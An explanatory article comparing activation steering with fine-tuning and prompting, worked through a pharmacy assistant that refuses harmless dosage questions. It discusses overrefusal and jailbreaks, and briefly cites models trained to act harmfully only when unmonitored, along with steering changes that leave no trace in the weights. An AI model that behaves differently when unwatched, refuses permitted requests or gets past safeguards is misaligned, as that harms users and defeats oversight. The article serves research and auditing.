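# Activation steering as a substitute for fine-tuning when conditions change

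## Three ways to adapt a model to new conditions

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior while the model runs. The operator adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the numbers the model computes as it produces each word, without changing the stored model. Researchers developed the main forms of the technique in 2023, partly to study models and partly to control them with little computation. The two better-known methods are fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, and prompting, which gives it written instructions.

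Operators need ways to adapt a model because conditions change once it is in use. Customers phrase things in ways nobody tested, the business adds a product line, or someone tries to trick the system. Whether steering can replace fine-tuning in these cases depends a good deal on where in the model each method acts.

### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Most current models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers.

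A model contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training fixes the weights, often billions of them, which are stored in a file and stay the same for every user and every question. The model computes activations afresh for each input. Here, an activation means the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave a description of the transformer that the early papers on steering borrowed. In this description each token has a running activation, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token. Each layer then reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

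x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

Here x(l) is the stream as it enters layer l, and f is what the layer computes with its weights. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each token separately. Attention is how the word "not" early in a sentence can affect a word near the end. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into probabilities for the next token.

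The residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, and it does no processing of its own. A vector that an operator adds therefore enters the sum in the same way as a layer's output. Elhage and colleagues also point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a single addition halfway through the model can influence every later layer. The stream has plenty of room for the added vector, since it holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

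### Where each method acts

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, replacing a weight matrix W with W + ΔW for every input. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes W and trains two small matrices whose product is ΔW. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16 million entries, while LoRA with matrices of 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000 trains 64,000.

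Prompting changes the model's input. The operator writes a system prompt, a text placed before every conversation, and its tokens affect later ones through the attention heads. This changes the activations indirectly, as the model's own layers process the text.

Steering changes the activations directly by replacing the activation x at a chosen layer with x + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The vector usually comes from comparing the model's activations on examples that show a behavior with those on examples that do not. Setting α to zero restores the original model exactly, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behavior.

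*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) compares a model's weights to a landscape and an answer to a path across it. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting changes where the path begins, and steering deflects the path partway along. The analogy is helpful but inexact, since under some conditions a steering vector and a change of weights amount to the same operation.

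An operator can also change how the next token is chosen after the model has computed its probabilities, or train token embeddings that don't correspond to real words. Neither method features much in the comparison with fine-tuning.

### Early history of steering

Steering predates the chat models people now apply it to. By 2016, researchers working on image generators could make a face smile by shifting the network's internal numbers along one direction. Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors for text in 2022, but each new vector required its own optimization. In 2023, two groups independently found methods that took less computation. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) shifted the outputs of selected attention heads toward truthful answers. This raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1% on a test built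 around common misconceptions. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced Activation Addition, which needs no optimization and only one pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Because a single pair gives a noisy vector, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over many pairs, often hundreds, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, published late that year. They tested the resulting vectors on seven behaviors of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, including refusal. These models are now several generations old, but the standard starting point is still to contrast pairs of prompts, average the differences and add the result to the model's activations.

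### A pharmacy's assistant and four kinds of shift

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant on its website that answers customers' questions about medicines. It handles messages such as "What is the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen for an adult?" without trouble. The chain then puts the same assistant in a messaging app, where customers write messages like "how much ibuprofen til its too much lol", and the assistant starts refusing and advises them to contact a crisis line. Only the customers' writing style has changed, since the weights and system prompt are the same as last month.

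This fault is called overrefusal, which means that the model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (Goyal and Daumé III, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to make a realistic prop knife for a play and is refused as if they were building a weapon. The pharmacy has to fix this without making the assistant answer requests it should refuse, such as a customer asking how to sedate a relative without the relative noticing.

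The pharmacy experienced a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a method was built on and the inputs it receives in use. A remedy that works under one kind of shift can fail under another. Four kinds come up repeatedly in research on steering and fine-tuning.

In a *shift of wording*, the request stays the same but its slang, spelling, length or tone changes, as with the customers in the messaging app. A new system prompt is also a shift of wording. If the pharmacy computes a steering vector in March and rewrites its system prompt in June, it is then using the vector with a prompt the vector wasn't built for, even if the customers have not changed.

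In a *shift of domain*, the subject is new. Suppose the chain begins selling veterinary medicines. A fix built from questions about human painkillers must now work on questions about worming tablets for dogs, where the facts, the risks and the line between harmless and harmful requests are different.

*Drift over a long conversation* is easy to overlook because each message may look ordinary on its own. By the fortieth message, thousands of tokens of earlier conversation feed into the model's activations. Researchers often build and test their remedies on single questions. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, extracted their steering vectors from multiple-choice questions with a one-letter answer. An operator has to measure whether such a vector has the same effect an hour into a chat.

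*Adversarial prompts* are inputs that someone has deliberately sought out to make the system fail. The most common is the jailbreak, a text written to get a model past its safeguards. Goyal and Daumé III treat jailbreaks as a distribution shift and test for them by placing a jailbreak text before a harmful request. A remedy that works on 99 messages out of 100 may still offer little protection if attackers can find the hundredth and share it.

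### What the pharmacy should want from a remedy

Goyal and Daumé III distinguish a method's efficacy from its specificity. Efficacy is how much the method changes the target behavior. For the pharmacy, that is how many more of the ordinary dosage questions the assistant answers after the fix. Specificity is how well the method leaves everything else unchanged, and they divide it into three kinds. General specificity concerns fluency and unrelated skills, so the assistant should still write clear sentences and do sums correctly. Control specificity concerns the behaviors closest to the target, which here means refusing requests that really are harmful. Robust specificity is control specificity under distribution shift, so the assistant should still refuse the customer with the sedative when the request includes a jailbreak.

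In each case, researchers score the changed model and the original on the same test and take the difference. The hard part is choosing the tests, and researchers have mostly chosen easy ones. Goyal and Daumé III reviewed the evaluations used in twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Most tested fluency or general knowledge, two tested the neighboring behaviors, and none tested whether those behaviors held when conditions shifted.

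A remedy can therefore fail in two ways when conditions change again. It can stop working, so that the model starts refusing again when customers use next year's slang. Or it can continue to work but gradually weaken the refusals that the pharmacy wants to keep. The second failure is worse in practice because customers who get answers do not complain.

Steering, fine-tuning and prompting can be compared on four grounds: robustness, side effects, cost and auditability. Cost includes the data and computing needed to build a remedy and whatever the remedy adds to the price of each answer. Auditability is whether someone outside the team, such as a regulator or the chain's own compliance officer, can establish that a change was made, what it did and when it was in force.

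Auditability gets the least attention in the technical literature. Ostermann and colleagues rate adaptation methods on eight criteria, among them reliability, generalization, specificity, computing and data efficiency, and reversibility. None of the criteria covers whether an outsider can reconstruct what an operator did, although usability includes how transparent a method's behavior is under analysis. They raise accountability only at the end of the paper, warning that behavior in a deployed system is harder to attribute because steering leaves the parameters untouched and can be applied dynamically. The pharmacy can therefore switch a fix off in a second, but it can also switch one on without leaving a trace in the weights.

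### What each remedy involves, and who can apply it

To fix the assistant by prompting, the pharmacy adds a few lines to the system prompt. These might state that customers write informally, that the assistant should answer questions about ordinary maximum doses, and that it should still refuse requests to harm someone. This takes an afternoon, mostly spent trying out phrasings, because models are sensitive to wording and to the order of examples. Anyone who can set a system prompt can do this, including nearly every business customer of every model.

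To fine-tune a model, staff collect messages in the new style and write good answers to them. Ideally, they also include harmful requests in the same style, answered with refusals, so that the model doesn't learn to comply with anything phrased casually. They then train the model, most likely with LoRA, test it and deploy it. They need either the model's weights or a vendor that sells fine-tuning on its own machines.

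That second option is becoming less available. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it. In July it shut out those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from January 6, 2027, no customer will be able to start a new training job. Models that customers have already tuned will run only until OpenAI retires the base model. A pharmacy with a tuned GPT-4.1 will lose it on January 14, 2027, eight days after OpenAI stops accepting new training jobs. Elsewhere, the choice of models is uneven. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, the documentation for Amazon's model-hosting service, lists fifteen models that customers can tune. Seven are Amazon's own, seven are versions of Meta's Llama, whose weights are already public, and the other is Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024.

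To steer the model, the pharmacy's engineers would gather examples of the assistant refusing and complying, compute a vector that separates the two, and subtract a multiple of it from the activations while the assistant writes its replies. They would try several layers and strengths before choosing a combination. Steering requires no training run, but the code must be able to change the model's activations as it runs. Li and colleagues say their method suits any GPT-style system whose internal activations and computation are accessible.

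Customers of a closed model can normally only send it text and get text back, so they can't steer its activations themselves. Sean Goedecke, who has written on his blog about why steering remains rare in products, notes that only the model's developer could find steering vectors for it or offer them to users. He adds that the large labs have little reason to do so, because they can train the model to behave as they want. There has been at least one exception. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek* describes a trial in which Anthropic let interested developers adjust a subset of its Claude models' internal features, which Anthropic selected, and asked for feedback in return.

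Only companies that develop models and operators who run open-weight models on machines they control can choose between steering and fine-tuning. A pharmacy that rents a closed model can often only prompt it. This comparison therefore assumes that the pharmacy runs an open-weight model of moderate size, such as Llama 3.1 8B, on its own servers, where it can use prompting, steering or fine-tuning.

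## How a steering vector is made and applied

Researchers usually make a steering vector by averaging a model's activations over examples that show a behavior, then subtracting the average over examples that don't. Panickssery and colleagues computed a vector this way in less than five minutes on a single graphics processor. Choosing the examples is harder, because the vector includes every consistent difference between the two sets, including unintended ones.

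### Choosing the examples

Suppose the pharmacy's engineers sort last week's messages into those the assistant refused and those it answered. If most of the refused messages are in slang and most of the answered ones are not, the difference between the two groups' average activations reflects both refusal and slang.

Matched pairs reduce this problem. Panickssery and colleagues ran each of their multiple-choice questions through the model twice, changing only the answer letter at the end. One question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. Subtracting the activations cancels everything the two versions share, but it leaves the difference between the letters, and the activations always separated by letter, whatever the behavior. An engineer who put every refusal under (A) would therefore get a vector that partly represents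 the letter A.

When no matched examples exist, a common workaround is to average the activations over the examples that show the behavior and subtract the average over the whole dataset, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes.

Artificial texts can be better material for a steering vector than real transcripts. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, November 2026) examines how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the math of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that tended to get stuck repeating itself. Astra wrote short texts with and without repetition and derived a direction from them. That direction worked substantially better than one built from Qwen's own answers, perhaps because the short texts differed in little besides the repetition.

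The examples also have to show the behavior itself. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared nine ways of extracting a vector in four open-weight models and found that largely separate directions control a model's self-reported willingness to take risks and how much risk it takes in a task. The pharmacy should therefore record its assistant refusing and answering customers, rather than its answers to a questionnaire about how cautious it is.

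### Taking the difference

Every token in a message has its own activation at every layer, so the engineers must decide which ones to record. Many researchers use the last token. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) gives the reason: by then, attention has brought in information from all the earlier text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods covering 500 concepts, instead averaged over all the tokens in each set of examples. In either case the formula is

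v = mean(positive activations) − mean(negative activations)

where the positive examples are those that show the behavior.

An activation has 4,096 numbers at each layer of Llama 2 7B, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the assistant's activations are (3, 1) and (1, 3) in two refusals, and (1, 1) and (−1, 1) in two answers. The refusals have a mean of (2, 2) and the answers a mean of (0, 1). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives v = (2, 1).

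A new message arrives with the activation h = (0, 2). Steering it with α = 0.5 gives

h + αv = (0, 2) + 0.5 × (2, 1) = (1, 2.5)

This pushes the assistant toward refusing. The pharmacy wants fewer refusals, so it would use α = −0.5 and get (−1, 1.5).

The dot product with v, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far an activation lies in the direction of refusal. The two refusals score 7 and 5, and the two answers score 3 and −1. The new message scores 2 without steering, 4.5 with α = 0.5 and −0.5 with α = −0.5.

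A careless choice of examples can contaminate a vector. In the same example, suppose the second number in each activation tracks how casual the customer's message is. The refused messages average 2 on casualness and the answered ones average 1, which produces the 1 in v = (2, 1). If the engineers replace the answered messages with ones as casual as the refused messages, at (1, 2) and (−1, 2), the vector becomes (2, 0) and steering no longer changes casualness.

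Another way to combine the recordings is to use principal component analysis to find the single direction along which the differences between pairs of activations vary most. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reviews the common methods and uses difference in means because it is simpler and well supported. On Wu and colleagues' benchmark, difference in means steered about twice as well as two methods based on principal components.

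### Removing a direction

Instead of adding a multiple of v, an operator can delete whatever part of the activation lies along v. This operation is a projection:

h′ = h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v

For the new message, h · v = 2 and v · v = 5, so the operator subtracts 0.4 × (2, 1) = (0.8, 0.4). This leaves h′ = (−0.8, 1.6), whose dot product with v is zero.

Removal doesn't require choosing a strength. Adding αv moves every activation by the same distance, while removal moves each activation as far as needed to bring its score to zero. The refusal at (3, 1) moves a long way, to (0.2, −0.4). The answer at (−1, 1) starts with a score below zero, so removal moves it slightly toward refusal, to (−0.6, 1.2).

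Ordinary answers also don't necessarily score zero. In this example they average 1, so removal moves a typical message slightly past that average, to zero. An operator who wants the assistant to behave as it does on ordinary questions may do better with a measured push than with removal.

### Choosing a layer and a strength

To choose the layer and the strength, the engineers compute a vector at each layer, add it at several strengths, and count the refusals on validation messages that they did not use to build the vectors.

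Panickssery and colleagues tried all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B Chat and found the largest effects at layer 13 and its neighbors. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the best layer was usually 14 or 15. Early layers may work poorly because they have no clear refusal direction. In plots of the smaller model's activations, refusing and complying examples didn't visibly separate until layer 10. They chose the layer using the same 50 questions on which they reported their results, which probably inflates the results a little.

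For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions, chose the best strength using five of them and reported the score on the other five. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, which fixes the direction, layer, token position and strength before any test, and repeats the test with random vectors of the same length. Adding any large enough vector will change what a model writes, so the pharmacy needs to know that its vector does more than a random one would.

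Strengths from different papers are not comparable, because the size of the push depends on both α and the length of v. In the two-number example, v has length √5 (about 2.24). If the engineers first shrink it to length 1, as Wu and colleagues do with most of their vectors, they need an α of about 1.12 to get the same push that α = 0.5 gave before. Too large a push damages the text, so Panickssery and colleagues limited their range of strengths.

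The last choice is where in the text to add the vector. Turner and colleagues added theirs at the start of the text, while Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every token after the user's prompt. To add the vector, an engineer attaches a short function, called a hook, to the chosen layer, and the software runs the hook each time that layer finishes its computation. The hook can also test the input and add the vector only to some messages.

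### Probes, trained vectors and autoencoder features

Besides difference in means, a steering vector can come from a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from an activation h whether the behavior is present. The probe converts h · w into a probability, and training adjusts the vector w to make the predictions match the labels. The operator then uses w as the steering vector.

A probe and a difference in means can give different directions. For the four activations in the example, a probe that chooses the dividing line with the widest gap on either side gives w = (1, 1), while difference in means gave (2, 1). The probe's line depends only on the examples nearest to it, so the answer at (−1, 1) doesn't affect it.

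An operator can also train the vector directly, which produces a supervised steering vector. The operator freezes the model's weights, adds a vector w to the activations, and adjusts w in small steps (gradient descent) to make the example responses as likely as possible. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure, but here only the few thousand numbers in w change.

Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 trains one vector, w, for both detection and steering. During training, it scores each token by h · w, where h is the token's activation, sets negative scores to zero, and averages the highest scores. It then adds w to the activations in proportion to that average. A penalty pushes the remaining scores toward zero. After training, the operator adds w like any other steering vector.

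Sparse autoencoders require no labeled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on a model's activations, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Another language model usually labels each feature based on the texts in which it is active, and an operator searches the labels for a suitable feature. Training the autoencoder is the most expensive step, so most operators rely on published ones, which exist for only a few model families. These include Llama 3.1, so the pharmacy could use this method.

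Wu and colleagues tested all of these on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive, which together cost less than a cent. In the table below, the detection score is the chance that a text containing the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is close to zero if any grade is.

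| Source of the vector | Data | Computation | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Examples with and without the behavior | Running the model on the examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Examples with and without the behavior | The same, plus fitting a small classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | Responses that show the behavior | Gradient descent through the frozen model | 0.912 | 0.026 |
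| ReFT-r1 | Labeled examples | Gradient descent through the frozen model | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder feature | No labeled examples, but a labeled autoencoder | Training the autoencoder once, then a search | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The probe detected concepts as well as difference in means did but steered less than half as well. A direction can reliably indicate a behavior without having much influence on it, so a probe's high accuracy is a poor reason to steer with it.

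The autoencoder result partly reflects the quality of the labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels often described individual tokens and missed broader ideas. The two gradient-trained vectors ranked first and last, so the training objective seems to matter a great deal.

Training can also work with a single example. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports on models fine-tuned to choose harmful options only in scenarios described as unmonitored. A vector trained on one monitored scenario also led them to choose harmful options in other monitored scenarios.

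In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) trained steering vectors without labels. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer each math problem several times, treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded the model for agreeing with it. The training changed only about 100,000 numbers, which the model adds to its activations across its layers. Accuracy on a set of 500 problems reached 76.67%, slightly higher than with the same kind of vectors trained on correct answers. The vectors also transferred to 4,500 problems not used in training. The method depends on majority answers being right fairly often, so it suits math better than refusals. If the pharmacy's assistant refuses a harmless question nine times out of ten, a majority vote would reward the refusals.

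### Steering less than a whole layer

A steering vector normally changes every number in an activation, and some of those changes may do harm. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tested this on one attention head in Llama 2 7B Chat, using yes-or-no questions. The unsteered model answered 70.52% correctly. Steering all 128 of the head's numbers at once raised this to between 71.56% and 73.70%, depending on the method, while steering number 84 alone raised it to 74.53%. Steering other single numbers lowered the score. They tried 32 of the 128 numbers individually, so the best of those scores will be high partly by luck.

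Their explanation starts from how a layer uses an activation. A layer multiplies the activation x by a weight matrix W, and the product is a sum over the columns of the matrix:

Wx = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Each number in the activation controls how much one column contributes to the result. Different columns promote different output tokens, so changing all the numbers at once promotes both helpful and unhelpful tokens.

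AUSteer scores each activation by counting how often its value is higher in the positive member of a matched pair than in the negative one. An activation that is higher in 90 of 100 pairs scores 0.9, as does one that is lower in 90. AUSteer keeps the highest-scoring activations, at most 100 from the whole model. If it ranked them by the size of the differences instead, later layers would dominate, because activations tend to grow from layer to layer.

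AUSteer then scales these numbers instead of adding a fixed amount, so the size of the change depends on the current input. With α = 1, a number that was higher in 90% of the pairs grows by 90%, so 2 becomes 3.8. A number that was lower in 90% of the pairs shrinks by 90%, so 2 becomes 0.2.

On Gemma 2 9B, Feng and colleagues measured average accuracy over five tests of common sense and arithmetic. The unsteered model scored 78.21%, Panickssery and colleagues' method 81.11%, and the better version of AUSteer 83.96%. Choosing at random which numbers to adjust gave only 79.08%, so most of the gain comes from picking the right ones. Replacing the scaling with a fixed shift lowered accuracy by about two points. In reducing toxic text, AUSteer's advantage over Panickssery and colleagues' method depended on the model. It was about five points on Llama 2 but only half a point on Gemma 2, where both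 methods were near 99%. None of these tests involved overrefusal, the pharmacy's problem.

A steering vector can also be taken directly from a single neuron, because each neuron in a transformer's multilayer perceptron always adds a multiple of the same fixed vector to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, then steered with those neurons' fixed vectors. In open-weight models, this worked about as well as trained methods and required no training or labeled examples.

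### The linear representation hypothesis

All of these methods assume that a behavior corresponds to a direction. This is a case of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a language model represents concepts as directions in its activation space. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, describes two parts of the hypothesis. Combining concepts corresponds to adding their vectors, and a more intense concept corresponds to a longer vector. If both hold for the pharmacy's assistant, doubling α gives more of the same behavior, and adding a refusal vector to a politeness vector gives polite refusals.

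*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the empirical support for the hypothesis as overwhelming, but adds the complication of superposition, which means that models represent many features in overlapping parts of the same space. Even if refusal is a direction, a vector computed from a limited number of examples can include parts of other concepts that happened to appear alongside refusal in those examples.

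*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) makes a stronger objection. Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, used gradient descent to train steering vectors on common language models. The training rewarded the desired responses and penalized vectors that shifted the model's output probabilities too far. One task was to reply in a negative tone to neutral requests, such as a request for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop.

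In one experiment, Hewitt trained a single direction that steered the model toward a different task at each of four strengths, and only that task. This would be like the pharmacy's assistant refusing at α = 0.5 and answering in a gloomy tone at α = 1. The result contradicts the claim that a longer vector means more of the same concept.

In the other experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered for a different task. Their sum steered for a third task, unrelated to either, which contradicts the claim that adding vectors combines their concepts. Both results are consistent with how transformers work. Every layer after the point of addition processes the changed activation nonlinearly, so the effects may not scale or add up.

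Hewitt sees no reason to call mean differences or autoencoder features more natural than vectors trained by gradient descent. He anticipates the objection that gradient descent can search thousands of dimensions for a direction with strange properties, whereas a difference in means comes from activations the model produced. He replies that an average of points in a high-dimensional space is an odd object too, and adds that trained vectors steer better and damage text quality less. He accepts that there may be a definition of naturalness that excludes his counterexamples, and invites anyone who cares about the distinction to propose one.

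That is a good answer to anyone who treats the hypothesis as a law. But Hewitt trained his vectors to behave this way, so his experiments show that such directions exist, not how likely an engineer is to get one by subtracting two averages. Panickssery and colleagues' results for Llama 2 13B are some evidence that ordinary vectors behave better. For six of seven behaviors, adding the vector made the behavior more likely and subtracting it made it less likely. For the seventh, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), both adding and subtracting lowered the probability slightly. The changes were also far from proportional. For example, the probability of coordinating with other AI systems rose from 0.22 to 0.39 when they added the vector but fell only to 0.20 when they subtracted it.

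Hewitt says his results don't rule out a weaker hypothesis, that models represent *some* concepts as directions in some contexts, and he grants that additive steering and linear probes both work well. Work published the same month supports this hypothesis. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

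For the pharmacy, the weaker hypothesis justifies looking for a refusal vector but not predicting its effects at untested settings. A good result at α = −0.5 is weak evidence about α = −1. If the engineers later add a second vector to shorten the answers, they need to test the two together, even if each worked well alone.

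## Where steering and fine-tuning are the same operation, and where they differ

In the simplest cases, a small edit to the stored weights has exactly the same effect as adding a steering vector through a hook, so an engineer doesn't need to keep the hook running. Conversely, some fine-tuned models are equivalent to the original model plus a steering vector. For most fine-tuning the match is only approximate, and for some changes it fails.

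### Writing a steering change into the weights

Many of a model's computations end with a matrix multiplication. Some models then add a bias, a fixed list of numbers that doesn't depend on the input. If the matrix W reads x and the bias is b, the output is h = Wx + b. Steering that output gives

h + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

which is what the model would compute if its bias were b + αv. Adding a fixed vector and changing a bias are therefore the same operation, provided the operator adds the vector at every token. Panickssery and colleagues added theirs only after the user's prompt, and a stored bias can't make that distinction.

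Removing a direction has an equivalent in the weights too. Let d be the steering vector shrunk to length 1, and write dᵀh for the dot product of d and h. Removing d from h = Wx gives

h′ = Wx − d(dᵀWx) = (I − ddᵀ)Wx

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The operator can get the same result by replacing W with (I − ddᵀ)W. This changes the weights by −d(dᵀW), a matrix of rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single vector, here d.

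In the pharmacy's two-number example, steering and editing the weights give the same result. Suppose W has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and a message produces x = (1, 1). Then Wx = (0, 2), and removing its component along v = (2, 1) gives (−0.8, 1.6), as before. The edited matrix has the rows (−0.2, −0.6) and (0.4, 1.2), and multiplying it by x also gives (−0.8, 1.6) without a hook.

This edit affects the output of only one matrix. The residual stream also contains what the embedding and the other layers have added, and some of that may lie along d. To keep d out of the stream entirely, the engineers would have to make the same edit to the embedding and to every matrix that writes to the stream.

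An operator may also want a push whose strength depends on the input. Suppose the engineers measure x with a second vector s and push along v in proportion to the result, s · x. Then

Wx + v(s · x) = (W + vsᵀ)x

so this is again a rank-one change to the weights. It is also the smallest possible LoRA, with one column and one row in place of the two matrices. A LoRA of rank 8 adds up eight such pushes, each with its own direction and its own way of measuring the input.

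Unlike any of these edits, a hook can check whether a message is in slang and then add either the whole vector or nothing. No change to W can reproduce that jump in strength from zero to α. A hook can also treat two customers differently at the same moment, while a stored edit applies to everyone who uses that copy of the model. When neither ability is needed, the operator can keep the change in a hook or in the weights, but an inspector who looked only at the stored weights would miss a change kept in a hook.

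### How GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen's weights

This algebra was central to a dispute in November 2026. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B by editing its weights directly, without training. Before the edit, Qwen got stuck in loops so often that 93% of its answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, reached the 32,768-token limit. After Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, 33.1% of answers reached the limit and the score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The researchers presented this as the start of a new way to optimize neural networks, in which language models reason about weights and rewrite them.

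Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that readers would assume Astra had worked on Qwen from raw numbers alone, because the same report described experiments in which it did so on tiny networks. For Qwen, Astra wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems.

The edit itself is simple. Let u be the direction that Astra derived from its short texts with and without repetition, shrunk to length 1. The multilayer perceptron in each layer ends with a matrix whose columns it adds to the residual stream in varying amounts. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, writes Astra's change to a column w as

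w → w − α(u · w)u

At α = 1 this removes u from the column, exactly as in the projection above. At larger values it reverses the column's effect. With α = 6, a column that used to push the model toward looping by 1 pushes it away by 5. Astra tried several versions in layers 15 and 19, each on a fresh batch of practice problems:

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
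| All columns, α = 2 | 43% |
| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The final version used the 64 columns per layer that wrote the most of u on looping text. Each of these columns changed by a multiple of the same vector, so the edit to each layer has rank one. At each token, the edited layer adds an amount of u to the residual stream that depends linearly on its activations.

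ZhiW and three co-authors at UC San Diego concluded that Astra had done activation steering and stored the result in the weights. They kept Astra's direction but trained what they call a sensing vector, which sets the steering strength. This improved the edit further.

Barry replaced the same part of Astra's work with a linear program, which finds the best solution under a set of linear constraints. The constraints required a strong push away from u on tokens deep inside a loop and almost none on tokens from productive reasoning. The program needed only 8 columns per layer and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests. It scored 47.8% with a direction computed from Qwen's own answers, so Astra's handwritten texts helped by about four points on mathematics. They didn't help at all on a test of following instructions, so their advantage is more modest than ZhiW's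 account suggests.

Ordinary training on the same model produced a different kind of steering. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, fine-tuned between 140 and 139,750 of Qwen's weights, those with the largest gradients, on the model's own correct answers, which took two to nine minutes on one GPU. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%, while training 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave only 16.3%.

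Qwen3.5-0.8B has no bias terms, but training produced nearly the same effect as adding them. Suppose one of the numbers in the input x is close to 5 at every token. Adding one fifth of v to the matching column of W then adds roughly v to the output at every token. In each of the first three layers, the largest gradients fell on the column matching the number that varied least, so the edit acted much like adding a constant vector. Syed added three fixed vectors to the unedited model and matched the accuracy of an edit confined to the columns for those nearly constant numbers.

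At the limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% in Syed's reproduction, while Syed's edits scored about 45.7%. Combining Astra's edit with the largest of Syed's, at half strength, raised the score to 62.2% and halved the number of tokens. The two edits evidently fix partly different faults.

These gains overstate how much the model's mathematical ability improved, because the edit to Qwen removed an obstacle to mathematics it could already do. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the unedited model scored between 44% and 52% in an independent run with its long reasoning mode off, the default setting. Astra also tried to improve Google's Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, and raised its score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

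### Fine-tuning that adds a constant vector

Syed's edit changed few weights by design. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found something similar in LoRA fine-tunes of Google's Gemma 3 12B that could have learned more complicated changes.

The aim was to explain why narrow training sometimes has surprisingly broad effects. In one task, the model learned to pick the riskier of two options, though neither was labelled as risky, and afterwards described itself as a risk-taker. In another, it learned the distances between "City 12345" and various real cities, and could then name the hidden city and answer questions about it. In a third, it was trained only on inputs and outputs of a function such as 3x + 2, and could later describe the function in words.

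Wang and colleagues trained a LoRA on a single layer and recorded the vector it added at each of 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Although the LoRA had 64 directions available, nearly all 40 vectors lay along the same line.

They also checked which output tokens this direction promoted in a model trained to choose safe options. The top ten included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering", "clarinet" and several words for reduction in other languages.

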